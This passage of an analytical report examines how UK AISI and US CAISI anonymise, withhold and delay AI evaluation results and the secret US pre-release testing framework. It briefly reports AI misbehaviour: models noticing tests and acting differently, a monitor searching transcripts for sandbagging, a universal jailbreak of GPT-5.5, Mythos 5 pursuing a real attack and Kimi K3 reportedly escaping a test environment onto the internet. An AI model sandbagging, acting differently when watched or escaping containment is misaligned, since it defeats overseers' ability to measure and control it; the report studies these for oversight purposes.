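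Leaving out a weak model does not change a chart's best-so-far line, but leaving out the strongest one makes the line too low. In comparisons of safeguards, the companies with poor defences may be the least willing to have them tested. If so, the true differences between companies would be wider than the tenfold one AISI found.

MPs have complained more about secrecy over access to models than about the labels on charts. In April 2024 the science committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether AISI had seen the new models that companies were about to release. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, declined to go into specifics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). The following month, Wired-Gov reported, the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release and to publish the developer's reasons. This modest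 step would have revealed who took part without revealing anyone's score.

Anonymity also removes public pressure on the company with the weakest defences. AISI reports weaknesses to the developers, who can then fix them. But if the differences between companies come down to effort, as AISI thinks, bad publicity might get a company to put more effort into its defences. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. A poor safeguard result may matter a good deal to a company that sells mainly to businesses, and not at all to one that markets its chatbot as less restricted than the others.

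### Whether the anonymity holds

AISI plots unnamed models by release date, and release dates are public. Suppose five companies each release four leading models a year, so that one comes out every 18 days on average. A reader who can read a point's date from the chart to within a week either way has a two-week window to search. If releases are spread at random, there is a 46% chance that no other model came out in that window, in which case the reader can identify the model.

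Some of AISI's charts also mark whether each model is a reasoning model. If half of all releases are reasoning models, the chance of a single match rises to 68%. The search narrows further when a model raises the best-so-far line, because it must have beaten every earlier model on the chart, and public leaderboards show which models were strong enough at the time. Releases that are close together make the search harder. Even so, a specialist could probably name a good share of the points on a chart like this in an afternoon, with some mistakes.

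The two systems in the safeguard comparison are much harder to identify. AISI says only that they came out six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The same made-up companies would have 40 releases in those two years, and about 45 pairs would be six months apart, give or take two weeks. Anonymity therefore works well for safeguards, about which customers have little other information, but poorly for the capability charts, for which public benchmarks are often a fair substitute.

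Readers can also identify models by comparing AISI's publications. One persuasion chart in the Trends Report shows how accurate the claims of Models A, B and C were. Models A and B appear in two experiments and Model C in only one, and AISI describes A and C as the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues name the most persuasive models as GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and they used the March version in only one of the two experiments. Model C must therefore be the March version and Model A must be GPT-4.5, which leaves the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as Model B.

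This does no harm, because the names had been public for months, but it suggests that AISI left names out as a general rule without weighing each case. The rule did nothing to protect OpenAI, and it hid from ordinary readers that more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

### The case for leaving names out

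AISI's aim of showing trends without comparing developers partly explains why the models are not named, but the UK government's factsheet gives no reason. There is still a reasonable case for leaving names out, based on how naming models would affect companies' willingness to cooperate, people's reading of the results, and the safety of the weaker systems.

Naming models in a report on trends can turn it into a contest, because it gives companies a reason to train their models for the test and journalists a reason to write about who won. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that in May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that companies could game evaluations by training on the test data or by choosing which evaluations to use. The warning was about AI testing in general. Named scores would increase the reward for this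 kind of gaming, though AISI's private tasks make it harder. However, the public sometimes needs a contest, and it would benefit if companies competed to have the safeguards that take longest to break, though not if they competed to score highest at hacking.

Small differences are also easy to over-read. Digital Watch lists GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better. But AISI could deal with this by publishing ranges, or by grouping models that it cannot reliably tell apart. Leaving out the names does not prevent over-reading either, since the comparison in the Trends Report that people stretched furthest, the 40-fold safeguard result, did not name the models.

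The argument for withholding names is stronger for safeguards. A chart showing which leading model can be jailbroken in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick would help anyone looking for a model to misuse. This is a good reason to withhold the name until the company has fixed the weakness, but not permanently. AISI did name GPT-5.5 when its evaluation found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, although a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking that the final version worked. Waiting for a fix makes no sense for open-weight models, since nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

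The most important argument against naming models is that companies expecting embarrassment could refuse to give AISI access, leaving the public with fewer named results. The named results of 2026 are evidence against this as a general claim. AISI published the cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July and the results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks in September, and in October it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a real attack. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November with its cyber safeguards off. Microsoft signed a partnership covering safeguard testing in May, days after the GPT-5.5 evaluation appeared.

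These results can't settle the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models in September, two months after the cheating results. The US government's reported request is a more likely explanation, but nobody outside the companies can rule out that the publicity played a part. The public also sees only what AISI published, so the record would look the same if a company had agreed to a test on condition that AISI not name it, or had persuaded AISI not to publish a post.

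Most of the named results also concern hacking ability, where a high score is good publicity as well as a warning. A company might welcome that publicity but refuse to appear on a chart showing whose safeguards fail fastest. None of the posts on AISI's list up to late October 2026 is presented as a named comparison of companies' safeguards. The named results on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not show whether companies would agree to one, because AISI could download those models and did not need anyone's permission to test them.

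Getting companies to agree to be named is also harder when a report covers many of them. If AISI needed consent from six companies and each independently had an 80% chance of giving it, all six would agree only about a quarter of the time. Naming only those that agreed would not solve the problem, because if five were named, readers could work out the sixth. This may be why AISI named individual models in 2024 and 2025 but none in the Trends Report.

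Companies would agree more easily to have their models named after a delay. By the time AISI named the models in its older hacking results in April 2026, newer models had overtaken most of them, and the companies had little to lose from being identified. AISI could publish each edition without names and release the names a year later. For safeguard results, it could wait until the company had fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model. The names would come too late for customers choosing a product, but researchers could check the trend and see which companies had been missing from it.

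## What is lost when methods and results are withheld

A report can name every model and still give readers no way to check the results. Anonymisation hides whose model got a score, while confidentiality hides the tests, the methods or the scores. AISI named GPT-6.2 Astra when it published the Zero Energy results, but outsiders cannot run a model on that network. AISI left the models' names out of the Trends Report's chart of scaffolds, but the test, SWE-bench, is public, so anyone can rerun it or look up the scores.

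### Reasons for secrecy and what they justify

In the Trends Report, AISI says that it withholds the details of high-risk tasks, and information about its methods for them, to prevent misuse. A task that asks for a virology procedure needs a marking guide that describes a good answer, so publishing the guide would come close to publishing the procedure. This reason will not weaken with time, because a dangerous procedure will still be dangerous in ten years. But it applies only to the content of the tasks. Publishing the number of tasks in a test, the token budget or the spread of the scores would not help anyone make a weapon.

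Testers also keep tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This reason applies to harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, but only while testers still use them. It does not justify withholding results, since knowing that one model scored 61% won't help another score higher.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep the scores of unreleased models secret, since publishing them would show rivals what a company has ready to sell. In May 2026, CAISI said that it had tested some state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. Most of this secrecy has no purpose after release, but a company may still call an embarrassing score confidential, and a testing body that depends on the company's goodwill will find it hard to object.

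State secrecy can justify hiding intelligence about attackers, or results that would show an enemy which defences fail. It is the hardest reason for outsiders to judge, because the explanation is usually secret too. Governments can stretch it beyond the test questions to the rules for testing, as the US government did in 2026.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps

AISI shares many of its testing tools. Anyone can download Inspect, its software for running tests, and Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for hacking tests. It has also published a paper on RepliBench and its statistical tools. A university could use these to build its own hacking tasks and run them much as AISI does, but it would not get AISI's scores, because those depend on AISI's own tasks.

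The Trends Report contains only some of the results that AISI had shared with government and AI companies. If AISI had run 20 sets of tests and published the 12 that showed the fastest progress, readers could not tell. The report does include some unexciting results, which is mild evidence against such selection. For example, AISI found that people's knowledge of political issues improved by almost the same amount whether they researched them with a chatbot or an internet search.

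Some findings also rest on records that AISI cannot easily release. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepts that its monitors may miss some sandbagging. An outside researcher with the transcripts could try a better monitor, but releasing them would also reveal the tasks.

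### Which trends an outsider could reproduce

The table sorts the main trends in the Trends Report by whether someone outside AISI could redraw the line from public material.

| Trend | Material | Could an outsider redraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of scaffolds on software work | SWE-bench, public | Yes |
| Lag of open-weight models | Artificial Analysis and METR, public | Yes, but perhaps with a different average |
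| Financial tools for AI agents | Public listings | Mostly |
| Persuasion | Experiments described in a paper | Yes, by recruiting thousands of people |
| Self-replication | RepliBench, described in a paper | In part |
| Length of software tasks | Private tasks | No |
| Hacking | Private tasks | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Private tasks | No |
| Strength of safeguards | Private attacks | No |

AISI measured the trend in financial tools using 27,899 listings of MCP servers, which are interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. It sorted more than 1,000 public servers that deal with finance into five levels by how much they let an agent do. New servers increasingly allowed high levels of autonomy between December 2024 and July 2025, with the sharpest rise in the final month. An outsider could collect the same listings but would probably put some servers in different levels, because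 a language model did the sorting, with human checks.

Most of the trends in the "no" rows are the ones that matter most to security. For hacking, outsiders have measured the trend with their own tasks. Irregular and Lyptus Research both found fast growth, so readers don't have to rely on AISI alone for the direction of the trend. They still have to rely on it for the level, and Peters's public tasks gave a very different one. Biology has no equivalent check, so if AISI's laboratory questions were easier than it thinks, few people outside the institute could find out.

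AISI could make its results much easier to check without revealing any tasks. It could publish a table with a numbered row for each of the 70 hacking tasks, a column for each model, and the number of successes in each cell. For 30 models that is 2,100 numbers, none of which would help anyone hack a computer. Readers could then compare models task by task, see whether a result depends on a few long tasks, and fit a different curve. Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch in METR's difficulty scale because they had METR's results for each task. Outsiders have found fewer faults in AISI's hacking trend partly because they have less data to examine.

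### Results that arrive late

Publishing a result late withholds it temporarily. AISI calculated its 4.7-month doubling time for the length of hacking tasks in February 2026 and published it in May. If task length was doubling at that rate, it grew by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6, in those three months. The table applies the same formula to other official results, but its growth column is only a rough guide outside hacking because the 4.7-month figure covers only that subject.

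| Result | From | Published | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, newest models | October 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Trends Report, length of hacking tasks | Mid-2025 | 18 December 2025 | Over 2 times |
| AISI's 4.7-month doubling time | February 2026 | May 2026 | 1.6 times |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 (release) | 8 July 2026 | 1.1 times |
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (release) | 23 July 2026 | Under 1.1 times |
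| CAISI on GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 (release) | 17 September 2026 | 1.2 times |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 13 November 2026 (end of tests) | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 times |

Reports on individual models came out within about five weeks, but trend estimates took longer. AISI's automated tests take only a week or two, so testing time does not explain the three-month wait. AISI may have held the estimate back to include Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested before publishing. If so, the delay was useful, because readers learned both the new trend and that two models had already exceeded it.

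A reader who knows when a test took place can multiply the result to account for steady growth since then, but this doesn't work when progress jumps, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. Until May, the latest doubling time AISI had published was still eight months. An organisation planning a year ahead from that figure would have expected task length to grow 2.8 times, when AISI's own staff had calculated 5.9 times.

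### The unpublished US framework

The US government has kept the rules of its testing secret, along with many of the results. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also told officials to develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability. The threshold that decides which models qualify is classified too. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order did not classify the framework itself.

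The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it would not describe the contents. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day, officials went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials planned to give the details only to participating companies. A second Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), found in September that even those companies could not scan or photograph the final text and were largely relying on memory.

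The public knows about the framework through leaks. An August Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), cites sources who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release, which would make test results more representative of the public product. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the framework exempts open-weight models, though officials said they were considering including them.

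Protect Democracy, a non-profit legal group, requested the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the White House science office sent it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people in the discussion. The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director said that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records and the reasons.

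- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order is exempt, it says, as internal deliberation and legal advice.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before release. The government says that it drew these names from confidential customer lists.

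The reason for withholding the customer lists is plausible, since companies ordinarily keep their customers secret. The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but officials had shown the text to staff from many companies in August. It is also hard to call the framework an internal deliberation when it is finished and outsiders have read it. The judge can read the seven pages in private and decide, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case documents.

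The White House's decision not to publish its AI model evaluation framework drew criticism from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The lawsuit is partly about power, because Protect Democracy fears that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies can now choose which of them may release their products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Industry had a more practical worry, that companies officials had not briefed might stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

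The most useful criticism distinguishes the tests from the rules. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked them to publish its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. A government could do this and still keep the hacking tasks secret. It might reasonably fear that a company would hold a model just below a published threshold, but officials may tell the companies best placed to do that what the threshold is even if it isn't published.

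Readers following trends also need the rules for which models a report includes. Without those rules, they could not tell why a model was missing from a future US report.

### How much CAISI has published

CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then, it and its predecessor had published five, or at most one in eight, judging by their reports and NIST's list of CAISI news. The five covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, a group of DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 brought the total to eight by early December.

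The public share may be even smaller. CAISI gave the figure in an announcement about its agreements with developers, and it may count only tests under those agreements. If so, it would exclude the tests of Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI could run without an agreement, and CAISI would have published two of more than 40 evaluations, both from 2024. Its reports on Chinese models do include scores for US models as a comparison, so the public has some information about those.

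In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month later, so either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws.

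The government's AI plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing these results, and asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements. Readers of CAISI's later reports cannot tell whether Chinese models had become less censored or CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship.

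CAISI, now called CAISSI, still leads the government's unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has also asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Outsiders may therefore learn much about how the US government thinks such tests should work but little about what its tests of American models have found.

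### Ways to check what stays secret

An outside auditor with security clearance could read the tasks, rerun some of them and say publicly whether the scores hold up. If the auditor ran 100 new attempts at a set of tasks, the measured success rate would fall within about 10 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, which would be enough to catch a gross error but not a small one. CAISI can test in classified settings and already brings in experts from across government through the TRAINS Taskforce, but these people work for the same government. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament is closer to an outside auditor, since its members read secret material to oversee the intelligence agencies.

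Requiring clearance also shrinks the pool of possible auditors. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026) noted that most staff at AI companies lack it, including many of the people who know most about getting the best out of a model. If an auditor can't explain a finding, the public has to take it on trust, as it does with AISI's findings. An audit still helps, because the public would be misled only if both AISI and the auditor were wrong or dishonest.

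Testers can publish tasks once they stop using them. AISI's narrow cyber suite looks like a candidate, because the best closed models now pass its longest tasks every time. But AISI used 70 of its tasks in July to measure how far open-weight models lag, and if the developers of those models could train on the tasks, the lag would seem to shrink. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR left out the tasks that METR had made public, mainly because a few machine-learning projects were among them. The model may have seen those projects in training, or it may be good at that kind of work.

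Retired tasks also tend to be the easy ones, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the rest. A random sample would be more representative. If 17 of the 70 hacking tasks were flawed, ten tasks drawn at random would include at least one flawed task about 95% of the time. Neither approach works for the laboratory tasks, because a dangerous task stays dangerous after testers stop using it.

Delayed release works better for scores than for tasks. AISI in effect did this in April 2026, when it named the models behind its older hacking results. Year-old data are still useful for checking the rate of progress, but at AISI's doubling time they describe models that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as today's models can. A fixed timetable would matter as much as the length of the delay. British statistical agencies announce their release dates in advance, which makes it awkward to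 hold back an unwelcome figure. AISI has set no such dates for the Trends Report.

Governments can also test the same model together, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Their assessment combined AISI's private cyber range with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Both tests ranked Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the best US models, so readers who cannot see the range have some public evidence for its result. However, Khanna cites reports that in August the model escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, which the July assessment had not mentioned.

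UK AISI and CAISI agreed on the text of their joint report, so it gives readers a single account, limited to what both were willing to publish. They gave the public a better check that same month by testing GLM-5.2 separately. They used different tests and found it equally far behind in hacking. For closed models, this kind of check requires both governments to have access, and AISI's access was in doubt as recently as September. When the White House briefed companies on its framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.
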